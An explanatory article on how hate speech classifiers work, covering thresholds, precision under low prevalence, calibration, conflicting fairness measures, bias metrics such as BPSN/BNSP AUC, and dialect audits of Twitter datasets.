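# Bias mitigation and quality assurance for automated hate speech detection

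## How hate speech classifiers work and whom their errors affect

A hate speech classifier is a program that estimates whether a text, usually a social media post or comment, attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. Platforms rely on classifiers because their users write far more than any staff could read. Neumann, Turk and colleagues report in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) that classifiers are now the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, while people mostly handle edge cases and appeals and label training examples.

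Classifiers can flag posts that the rules allow and miss posts that the rules forbid. These errors amount to bias, not just a problem of overall accuracy, when they fall more heavily on the users of one dialect or leave one group less protected from abuse than another. Bias mitigation aims to reduce those gaps. It has to be accompanied by quality assurance, which checks both the labelled examples that engineers use to train a classifier and the decisions the classifier makes in use.

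### From a written rule to a decision

In February 2025 a Facebook user commented on an advertisement for the Netflix show *Love on the Spectrum*, calling people on the spectrum "a different species of human" and mocking an acquaintance by name. Meta, which owns Facebook, initially left the comment up. After a user appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the company removed the comment and acknowledged in its notice *Comment targeting people with Down Syndrome* (2025) that the comment broke the rules. Meta uses both software and people in its reviews, so a classifier may not have caused this error, but tracing the comment through a typical classifier pipeline shows where such an error can begin.

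The pipeline starts with a written rule. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans direct attacks on people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as disability, and its more serious tier covers comparisons with insects, microbes and "subhumanity". The policy exempts satire, hateful words repeated to condemn them, and slurs that people use about themselves. The last two exceptions apply only when the speaker's intention is clear; otherwise, Meta may remove the post.

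A rule like that is too abstract to train a model on, so staff turn it into guidelines for annotators, the people who will label posts. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, call this operationalisation. Most posts are harmless, so a random sample would contain little hate. Dataset builders therefore search for hateful posts to label. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets and found that keyword search was the most common method. Other teams collect the replies to pages that attract abuse, or everything that certain users write. A search for slurs would miss a phrase like "a different species of human".

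Annotators, who may be people or language models, read each sampled post and choose a label. They often see only the text, without the author, the thread or the advertisement above it. Without that context, "a different species of human" could be mistaken for a compliment. Several annotators usually label the same post, and a vote commonly settles disagreements.

Next, an algorithm trains the model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model gives each new post a score, typically between 0 and 1, that represents its confidence that the post is hateful. The platform has to set a threshold above which it reviews, downranks or removes a post, according to TSPA, the professional association for people who work in platform safety. For example, it might remove everything above 0.95 and send anything between 0.7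 and 0.95 to a reviewer. At Meta, one model makes the prediction and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or passes it to human review, according to the company's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). The reviewers' decisions go back into training.

Suppose the comment about a different species scores 0.3. It reaches neither queue and stays up until somebody reports it. No reviewer sees it before then, so no corrected label enters the training data.

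### Hate speech, toxicity and offensive language

What a score measures depends on the instructions the annotators followed. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) points out that definitions in computational research mostly take the form of such instructions. Their purpose is to produce consistent labels rather than to settle what hate speech is.

Hate speech attacks or demeans people for a protected characteristic. Toxicity is a broader term, which Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) use in *Lost in Moderation* for rude or disrespectful language in general, whether or not it targets a group. Offensive language is also a broad term, covering strong rudeness and profanity. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) classifies hate speech as a type of offensive language, along with personal attacks, which target an individual for reasons that may be unrelated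 to that person's identity.

Three invented examples show how profanity, toxicity and hate speech differ. "This fucking train is late again" is profane but demeans nobody. "You are an idiot" is toxic but doesn't attack a group. "People of that faith should not be allowed to vote" contains no rude words, but it is hate speech under Meta's policy, which forbids calls to deny a group its political rights. Definitions of "toxic" also vary. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reserves the term for vulgar or profane text, which includes the complaint about the train but probably not "You are an idiot."

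A dataset built for one of these concepts can therefore give misleading results when used for another. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues had crowdworkers sort tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language and neither. *Beyond Toxic* (2023) reports the breakdown as 5.8% hate speech, 77.4% offensive language and 16.8% neither. If a developer merged the first two classes into a single "harmful" label, only about 7% of the harmful examples would be hate speech. A model trained on them would mostly detect offensive language, even if it were called a hate speech detector.

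The same confusion distorts testing, because an error rate means little unless one knows which definition the labels follow. If someone tests a toxicity model against hate speech labels, every flagged insult that attacks no group counts as an error, even though it is toxic by the model's own definition. Platform rules can also differ from a dataset's definition. Meta allows allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, which a dataset builder with a broader definition might well label as hateful. A model trained on those labels would then remove speech that Meta permits.

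### Three kinds of system

To produce the fine-tuned model at the end of this pipeline, developers take a language model already trained on large amounts of general text, such as BERT, and train it further on labelled posts. The written policy is not part of this training. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier has to infer the policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the rest. It can run quickly and cheaply. With thousands of examples, an occasional wrong label also tends to have little effect, but a bias that most annotators share still affects the model. When the policy changes, someone has to prepare new labels and retrain the model.

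A commercial scoring service lets customers query a trained model but not inspect it. The best-known example is Perspective API, from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the API will remain active only until 31 December 2026. The customer sends a short text, without its author, target or conversation, and gets back a toxicity score along with scores for attributes such as threat, insult and identity attack. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, warn against overinterpreting the score. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the post is severe. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection of texts that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike real comment sections. Each customer picks a threshold, and the provider can retrain the model without notice, which may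 change a post's score.

A general language model can apply a moderation rule without being trained on posts labelled for that rule. The operator gives it a policy prompt, which contains the rule in ordinary language and the post to be judged. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a setup in which the model receives an instruction, a policy and the content, and its output includes a probability that the content violates the policy. The operator compares this probability with a threshold. Google's ShieldGemma, for instance, derives its score from the probabilities of the answers "Yes" and "No" (Chance and Chang, *Policy Over Purpose*, 2026). To change the rule, the operator edits the prompt. However, such models can be slow and expensive to run, and OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which content its own policy-reading model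 should examine. Neumann and colleagues add that the developer's instructions take priority over a policy prompt, so including a rule in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Operators also still need labels, because comparison with human judgements remains a main way to check whether the model applies the policy as intended. Meta (2026) has announced a gradual move to what it calls more advanced AI systems for enforcement.

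### The four possible outcomes

All these systems end in a decision about a post, and the decision can turn out in four ways.

| | The system flags the post | The system does not flag the post |
|---|---|---|
| **The rules forbid the post** | True positive: hate speech caught | False negative: under-blocking |
| **The rules allow the post** | False positive: over-blocking | True negative: permitted speech left up |

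Over-blocking silences people who have done nothing wrong, and under-blocking leaves people exposed to abuse. The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the classifier wrongly flags as hateful, and the false negative rate is the share of hateful posts that it misses. Raising the threshold never increases the false positive rate and never reduces the false negative rate.

A tester has to know which row of the table each post belongs in, and usually has only the annotators' labels to go by. If the annotators and the classifier make the same mistake, the test counts the result as correct. This is the main reason checking labels is part of the study of bias.

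### Speaker bias and target bias

A classifier has speaker bias when its error rates differ depending on who wrote the post. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two sentences that mean the same thing, "I saw him yesterday" and "I saw his ass yesterday". The second is in African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and AAE speakers understand it as harmless. Perspective scored the first at 6% and the second at 95%. A site with a removal threshold anywhere between those scores would remove only the AAE sentence.

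Target bias means that a classifier's error rates differ depending on which group a post is about. If a classifier catches crude racial slurs but misses coded contempt for disabled people, such as the comment about a different species, disabled users get less protection, regardless of who wrote the posts. Target bias can also take the form of over-blocking. Identity terms are words that name a social group, such as "Muslim" or "gay". If these terms appear mostly in abusive training examples, a classifier may flag harmless posts that merely contain them.

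One system can have both biases. Suppose it gives the harmless AAE sentence a score of 0.95 and the hateful comment about disabled people a score of 0.3. A threshold of 0.7 removes the sentence and leaves the comment up. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would remove both, and raising it to 0.97 would leave both up. No threshold removes only the comment, because the harmless sentence has the higher score. A model that gives great weight to rude-looking words and little to meaning would produce this pattern. Both biases can also affect the same person, as when a Black user's harmless posts are removed while racist posts about Black people stay up.

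### Reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and implicit hate

The hardest posts for all three kinds of system are those whose wording points one way and whose meaning points the other.

Reclaimed slurs are insults that the targeted group has adopted for its own use, as a sign of pride or familiarity. "Queer" is a common example. The same word can still wound when an outsider uses it. If an identical sentence is friendly from one writer and hateful from another, a system that receives only the sentence must give both the same score. It will therefore be wrong about one of them at any threshold, however much text it is trained on. Information about the speaker would help, but platforms may not have it, and collecting it raises privacy problems.

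Counter-speech quotes or answers hate in order to oppose it. Someone who reposts the line about "a different species of human" with the words "this is what my son has to read" repeats every hateful word of the original. Here the evidence of intent is usually in the text or in the post it replies to, so a system could in principle classify it correctly, but one that responds mainly to the quoted words will misclassify it.

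Implicit hate uses stereotype, irony or code instead of slurs or explicit insults, so it tends to cause under-blocking, whereas the other two cause over-blocking. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues quote a sentence that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, which is plainly racist but names no race. It is not always clear what counts as implicit hate. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, count patronising remarks such as "Wow, you're so brave for living with a disability" as implicit bias against disabled people. Many disabled readers may find such a remark hurtful, but Meta's policy does not clearly forbid it, so a classifier that leaves it up under that policy has arguably made no error.

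Researchers study these errors in several ways. Theoretical work identifies which goals conflict regardless of the model. Dataset audits and experiments on annotators trace bias to samples and labels, tests with constructed sentences show how a model responds to a single change of wording, and mitigation experiments measure how much a remedy helps. Evidence about systems in daily use comes from outside audits of commercial services, the platforms' own records, and users' appeals, complaints and survey answers. This evidence comes from uncontrolled conditions, but the posts and their consequences are real.

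## Theory: thresholds, rare events and fairness measures that conflict

Better data or a stronger model can reduce many classification errors, but some limits come from arithmetic. When hateful posts are rare, a classifier with a low false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. When hateful posts are more common in one group than in another, a classifier that makes mistakes cannot treat the groups equally by every reasonable measure. These limits apply to any classification method, including human moderation.

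### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose users write 1,000,000 posts, of which 0.5% are hateful. A classifier catches 80% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Hateful posts | Permitted posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 4,000 | 9,950 | 13,950 |
| **Not flagged** | 1,000 | 985,050 | 986,050 |
| **Total** | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,000 of the 13,950 flagged posts are hateful, so the precision is about 29%. There are 199 permitted posts for every hateful one, so wrongly flagging 1% of the permitted posts produces more flags than correctly flagging 80% of the hateful ones. The low precision doesn't show in the overall accuracy, which is about 98.9%. A program that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, about 99.5%.

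Precision depends on the prevalence of hateful posts as well as on the two error rates:

precision = (prevalence × share of hate caught) / (prevalence × share of hate caught + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

In a test set where half the posts are hateful, the same classifier would have a precision of 98.8%. Its precision would be far lower on a real platform, where hateful posts are rarer.

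The real prevalence of hate speech is low. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label random samples of tweets from one day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets broke Twitter's hate speech policy, ranging from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. If the classifier above had the same error rates in both languages, its precision would be about 33% in French and 8% in Portuguese. Measured prevalence also depends on how hate speech is defined. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a broader definition for tweets from the same day and found an average prevalence of 0.7%.

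To reach 90% precision while catching 80% of the hate, the classifier in the example could wrongly flag only about one permitted post in 2,240. Raising the threshold helps only if hateful posts dominate the highest scores, and in the 2026 study they often didn't. On average, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of scores were offensive but attacked no protected group. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold in any language that gave high precision and also caught a high share of the hate.

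### Setting the threshold from the costs of error

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, so the best place for it depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a post is hateful. Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and leaving it up is a mistake with probability p. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrong removal and C_FN the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Removal has the lower expected cost when

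(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. The costs need not be monetary, because only their ratio affects the threshold.

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong removal is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 0.8. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrong removal, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the platform should then remove some posts that are probably permitted. Elkan points out that a bank can similarly be reasonable in refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

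The rule also works in reverse, so a platform that removes everything scored above 0.95 is acting as if a wrong removal were 19 times as bad as a miss, even if nobody there chose that ratio. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers of commercial services give customers better guidance on setting thresholds.

Human review adds a third option. Suppose the reviewer is always right and each review carries a loss of C_R. Review then has a lower expected loss than leaving the post up when p is above C_R / C_FN, and a lower expected loss than removing it when p is below 1 − C_R / C_FP. A platform that sends posts with p between 0.7 and 0.95 to a reviewer is therefore treating a wrong removal as equal to 20 reviews and a miss as equal to 1.4.

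A different judgement about how serious each error is gives very different thresholds. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) treats wrongly allowing hate as the more serious error and sets a stricter limit on it than on wrongly flagging permitted posts. Searching for the pair of thresholds that needs the fewest reviews within those limits gives 0.031 and 0.80, so a post with a score of 0.04 would go to a reviewer.

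The relative harm of the two kinds of error also determines whether automatic removal is worthwhile at all. In the million-post example, removing everything the classifier flags would take down 4,000 hateful posts and 9,950 permitted ones. That is better than removing nothing only if leaving up a hateful post is at least about 2.5 times as bad as removing a permitted one.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, makes a similar comparison between language models, using about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. The cost formula is

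cost = (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate + prevalence × λ × false negative rate

where λ is the number of false positives that are as bad as one miss. One model, OLMo-2-7B, wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Another, Qwen2.5-32B, wrongly flagged 19% and missed 9%. Qwen has the lower cost when half the items are harmful and the errors count equally, but OLMo does better when harmful content is rare.

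Neither model would be a good choice for automatic removal at a prevalence of 0.5%. With those error rates, flagging nothing would do less harm than using either model unless a miss was more than 40 times as bad as a false positive. This estimate probably exaggerates the problem, because some of the benchmarks contain harmless items that their designers chose to be difficult, and ordinary posts should cause fewer false positives.

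### When a score is not a probability

The cost rule works only if p is calibrated, and classifiers' scores often aren't. If they are calibrated, about 80% of the posts with a score of 0.8 are hateful, and likewise for every other score.

One cause is a change in prevalence. Suppose a model is calibrated on a dataset in which half the posts are hateful, then used on a platform where only 0.5% are. Elkan's correction is easiest to follow in odds. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the post is hateful. The dataset had one permitted post for every hateful post, but the platform has 199, so the correction divides the odds by 199, which gives a probability of about 9%. A platform that removed posts with this score would usually be making a mistake.

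The correction assumes that only the proportion of hateful posts differs between the dataset and the platform, and that the hateful posts themselves are similar. That assumption is doubtful if the dataset builders found their examples by searching for slurs. Checking the scores against a random sample of the platform's own posts is safer.

Overconfidence is another cause. All six general-purpose language models that Hu tested assigned their answers higher probabilities than their accuracy justified. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a constant that engineers fit to labelled examples. The constants ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. A constant of 9 reduces a probability of 99% to about 62%.

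Temperature scaling reduced the models' calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6. It did not change which items they flagged at a threshold of 0.5, because probabilities above 0.5 stayed above 0.5. At a threshold of 0.8, however, the item that went from 99% to 62% would no longer count as a violation. Temperature scaling also keeps the items in the same order, so it cannot help a model that ranks harmless posts above hateful ones.

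### What it could mean to treat groups equally

In this example, groups A and B have 1,000 posts each, of which 100 are hateful in group A and 300 in group B. A test for speaker bias would group posts by author, such as AAE speakers and everyone else, while a test for target bias would group them by the people they are about.

Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of posts in both groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to it. First, it rules out a perfect classifier if the groups post hate speech at different rates, such as 10% of posts in group A and 30% in group B. Second, a bad classifier could satisfy it by flagging the right posts in one group and an equal share of arbitrary posts in the other.

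Hardt and colleagues instead propose equalised odds, which requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. A perfect classifier meets this requirement whatever the prevalence in each group.

Their weaker alternative, equal opportunity, applies only to people who deserve the better outcome. In lending, for example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one regardless of their group. In moderation, the better outcome depends on whose interests are considered. Authors benefit when a permitted post stays up, so for them equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. The people a hateful post attacks benefit when the platform removes it, so for them it means equal false negative rates. A claim that a classifier satisfies equal opportunity is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the error rate.

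Calibration within groups requires a score to mean the same thing in each group. In both group A and group B, for example, 80% of the posts that score 0.8 should be hateful. Otherwise, a decision-maker has a reason to treat the same score differently depending on the group, as *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out.

A related measure, predictive parity, requires precision above a chosen threshold to be equal in the two groups. Calibrated scores do not guarantee this, because the scores above the threshold may be distributed differently in each group.

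### Why the measures conflict

Suppose that in each group the classifier catches 80% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the permitted ones, so it satisfies equalised odds. In group A it flags 80 hateful posts and 45 permitted ones, a precision of 64%. In group B it flags 240 hateful posts and 35 permitted ones, a precision of 87%. A flag on a post in group A is therefore much more likely to be wrong, even though the error rates are the same in both groups.

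Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this is unavoidable, using an equation that holds for any classifier:

false positive rate = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If prevalence differs between two groups, at least one of the other three quantities generally has to differ too. The table shows what happens if group A stays the same and group B changes to match it on two of the three.

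| What is equal in both groups | Precision, A and B | Hate caught, A and B | Permitted posts wrongly flagged, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both error rates | 64% and 87% | 80% and 80% | 5% and 5% |
| Precision and hate caught | 64% and 64% | 80% and 80% | 5% and 19% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 64% and 64% | 80% and 21% | 5% and 5% |

With equal precision here, group B either gets almost four times as many wrong flags or loses most of its protection from hate. Chouldechova suggests that letting precision differ may be the best choice in at least some cases. One way to do this is to give each group its own threshold, though that requires knowing which group a post belongs to.

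The equation came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that its high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups. The two findings were compatible because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

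Similar gaps exist in data on online abuse. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments from online forums. Annotators rated 8% of all comments as toxic, but 28% of those that referred to homosexual people.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a related result that applies to the scores before anyone chooses a threshold. It concerns three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, permitted posts have the same average score in both groups, and so do hateful posts.

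A short calculation shows why these conflict. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals the share of its posts that are hateful, which is 0.1 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Suppose hateful posts average 0.7 in both groups. In group A they contribute 0.07 to the overall average of 0.1, so the permitted posts, which make up 90% of the group, must average about 0.03. In group B the hateful posts contribute 0.21 to the overall average of 0.3, so the permitted posts must average about 0.13. Permitted posts in group B therefore score almost four times as high on average as those in group A, only because more of the group's other posts are hateful.

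The conflict disappears only with perfect prediction, where every hateful post scores 1 and every permitted post scores 0, or when prevalence is equal in the two groups. With equal prevalence, even a useless classifier that gives every post the same score could satisfy all three conditions. Chouldechova's equation, which concerns decisions rather than scores, is slightly less restrictive. A classifier that never flags a permitted post has 100% precision in every group, and it can have equal false negative rates even if it misses some hate.

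Requiring the three conditions to hold only approximately does little to resolve the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues show that this is possible only if prediction is close to perfect or the prevalences are close to equal. Prevalences of 0.1% and 0.3% are close in absolute terms, so the average scores of permitted posts could be almost identical in the two groups. But a classifier that caught 80% of the hate speech and wrongly flagged 1% of permitted posts in both groups would have a precision of 7% at the lower prevalence and 19% at the higher.

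Sometimes the gap in prevalence comes from the test set rather than the platform. If dataset builders search for abuse of one religion but collect posts about another at random, they create a large gap that may not exist among ordinary posts. Before accepting a trade-off between groups, a tester should check whether the gap also appears in a random sample.

### Measuring bias without a threshold

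Error rates and precision describe a classifier at one threshold, but customers of the same scoring service may choose different thresholds. Researchers therefore also use AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random hateful post above a random permitted one. An AUC of 1 means that every hateful post scores above every permitted one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Researchers at Jigsaw adapted AUC to measure bias in toxicity models, so the comparison below is between toxic and non-toxic comments.

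The simplest approach is to calculate AUC separately for the comments that mention each identity, but this can miss a serious bias. If the word "gay" adds the same amount to the score of every comment containing it, those comments stay in the same order and their AUC does not change. But harmless comments about gay people may then score higher than toxic comments about other subjects.

Dixon and colleagues introduced pinned AUC in 2018 to detect such shifts. A tester mixes the comments that mention an identity with an equal number drawn from the whole test set, then calculates the AUC of the mixture. The model appears most biased for the identity with the lowest value. According to the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), Dixon and colleagues also introduced equality differences, which compare the error rates for each identity term with the overall rates and so depend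 on a threshold.

A year later, some of the same researchers warned against using pinned AUC on most real data (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019, *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*). They tested an early version of Perspective on artificial sentences, half of which were toxic for each identity term. The pinned AUC for "gay" was 0.87. When they deleted half of the non-toxic sentences containing the word, the value rose to 0.91, which made the same model look less biased.

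The reason is that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs. One compares toxic and non-toxic comments within the identity group, and another does so within the background, meaning the rest of the data. The other two compare toxic comments from one group with non-toxic comments from the other. Each AUC is weighted by its share of all the pairs. In the original test set, most of the model's mistakes were in the comparison between non-toxic "gay" sentences and toxic background sentences, which had a weight of about 25%. Deleting non-toxic sentences reduced that weight to about 17%, which hid some of the bias.

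Reporting the comparisons separately avoids the problem. *Nuanced Metrics* gives three of them names:

| Measure | Source of the non-toxic comments | Source of the toxic comments | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The identity group | The identity group | The model cannot tell toxic from harmless comments about this group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | The identity group | The background | Harmless comments about the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
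| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | The background | The identity group | Toxic comments about the group score too low, so false negatives are likely |

For sentences containing "homosexual", the early Perspective model had an excellent subgroup AUC (0.98) and BNSP AUC (1.0), but its BPSN AUC was 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence with that word was more likely than not to score above a toxic sentence without it. After Jigsaw added training data to reduce the bias, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91. For "gay", it rose from 0.57 to 0.84.

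The three AUCs detect only differences that put toxic and harmless comments in the wrong order. Borkan and colleagues propose the average equality gap to detect smaller shifts. For toxic comments, it is 0.5 minus the probability that a random toxic comment from the background scores higher than a random toxic comment about the identity group. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means that comments about the group tend to score higher. A second version compares harmless comments in the same way. Neither version detects a group whose scores have the same average as the background but are more spread out.

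### How a high AUC can hide bad decisions

The classifier in the million-post example catches 80% of the hate with a false positive rate of 1%. If the scores of hateful and permitted posts follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an excellent AUC of about 0.987. Yet 71% of the posts it flags are permitted. AUC is based on comparing one hateful post with one permitted post, so it doesn't reflect how rare hateful posts are.

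The Twitter data show the same pattern. Across languages, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so the scores rank tweets well. At the average prevalence of 0.29%, however, only about 1,450 of the 32,000 top-scoring tweets in a million would be hateful. Removing all 32,000 would be indefensible under almost any weighting of wrongful removals against missed hate speech. The ranking is still useful for deciding what human reviewers should read first, which is the use Tonneau and colleagues recommend.

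A high AUC can also hide unequal treatment of groups. Suppose that scores are spread evenly over these ranges:

| | Permitted posts | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| **Group B** | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

Every hateful post scores above every permitted post, so the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs are all 1. A threshold of 0.55 would make no errors. At 0.45, the platform would wrongly flag half of the permitted posts in group B and none in group A. At 0.7, it would miss half of the hateful posts in group A and none in group B. An audit should report both the average equality gap, which would reveal the shift in scores, and the error rates at the platform's own threshold, because only those would show how many people the shift affects.

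### Costs, values and labels

The cost rule turns a judgement about harm into a threshold, but it does not supply that judgement. Wrongly removing a post harms its author, while leaving a hateful post up harms the people it attacks. A platform that sets the cost ratio by itself may give most weight to whichever error brings it more complaints. A single ratio may also be too crude. Elkan notes that costs can vary from case to case, since approving a fraudulent payment costs a bank the amount of that payment. By the same reasoning, a violent threat that a million people will see justifies a lower threshold than an insult that ten people will see.

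Mathematical results do not settle which fairness measure to use. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend how to resolve the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) shows that demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity are all special cases of equality of opportunity in the broader sense used by economists and philosophers, so someone who supports that general principle could defend any of them. For hate speech detection, there is a reasonable case for putting error rates first, because they reflect how the system affects people who post harmless content and people who face abuse. Precision matters more to the reviewers who must work through the flagged posts.

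All of these calculations also assume that the labels are correct. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not always hold. Chouldechova raises a similar problem with crime data, which include only the offenders whom the police identify. In hate speech research, the cutoff for labeling a post hateful can also change the result. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the moderation tool on the streaming site Twitch, used a dataset that records how far annotators agreed that each sentence was offensive. When the auditors lowered the agreement needed to count a sentence as hateful, they included subtler examples, and the tool caught a smaller share of the hate.

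Labelling mistakes are especially damaging when hateful posts are rare. Suppose annotators correctly identify all 5,000 hateful posts in the million-post example, but also mark 1% of the permitted posts as hateful. They would label 14,950 posts as hateful, two-thirds of them wrongly. A perfect classifier would flag only the 5,000 hateful posts, so when tested against these labels it would appear to miss 67% of the hate.

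If the annotators' mistakes fell mainly on posts in AAE, a classifier that copied their labels exactly would satisfy equalised odds and all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, while wrongly removing AAE speakers' posts.

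## Audits of labelled datasets: dialect, sampling and definitions

In 2019 two research teams looked for bias against African American English (AAE) in widely used Twitter datasets, and both found that models trained on them flagged AAE far more often than other English. The models they tested are now outdated, but the audits remain standard evidence on dialect, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) draws on both. The cause of the gap is less certain, because bias can enter a dataset through the labels, the choice of posts or the definition of hate speech.

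### Dialect and toxicity labels

Sap and colleagues examined two datasets. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues published the first in 2017, with about 25,000 tweets collected using search terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary. Founta and colleagues published the second in 2018, with about 100,000 tweets labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none".

Neither dataset records dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it with a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built in 2016 from about 60 million tweets with known locations in the United States. Blodgett's team matched the locations with census figures on race and ethnicity, and the model learned which words were typical of each population. For a new tweet, it estimates how likely the language is to be AAE or "white-aligned" English, without any direct information about the author.

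The estimated probability of AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the 2017 dataset and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the Founta dataset. Correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 in the 2017 dataset and 0.14 in the Founta dataset. To check whether a single word was responsible, Sap and colleagues recalculated the correlations for one word at a time, leaving out the tweets that contained it. Almost all the correlations persisted. The main exception was the correlation with "hateful" in the Founta dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "a", a form that many Black speakers use in a friendly or neutral way.

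Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset. The first network wrongly classified 46% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of the white-aligned ones. The second wrongly classified 26% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets.

Overall accuracy did not reveal this. The first model correctly classified 94% of the AAE tweets and only 88% of the white-aligned ones. These figures are compatible only if at least 88% of the AAE tweets in the test set were labelled "offensive". A model trained on such a sample can learn to treat the dialect as a sign of offensiveness, even if every label is correct.

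The gap also appeared in tweets outside the two datasets. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the first model gave AAE tweets an average probability of 39% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. Among tweets by survey participants who reported their own race, the averages were 20% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors.

### The same comparison across five datasets

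Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, audited five datasets. For one, Waseem and Hovy (2016) searched Twitter for 17 terms and labelled a sample of the results as racist, sexist or neither. For another, Waseem (2016) relabelled some of those tweets and added new ones, this time with feminist and anti-racism activists as annotators. For a third, Golbeck and colleagues (2017) used ten keywords and phrases to find tweets, which they labelled as harassment or not.

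The auditors trained the same kind of simple classifier, based on words and short phrases, on each dataset. They ran all five classifiers on tweets by users whose language was, according to the Blodgett model, at least 80% Black-aligned or at least 80% white-aligned. Each ratio in the table is the first group's flag rate divided by the second's. The last two columns cover only tweets that contain a particular word.

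| Training dataset and label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio, all tweets | Ratio, n-word ending in "a" | Ratio, "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2017 dataset: hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 2017 dataset: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
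| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Founta: hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

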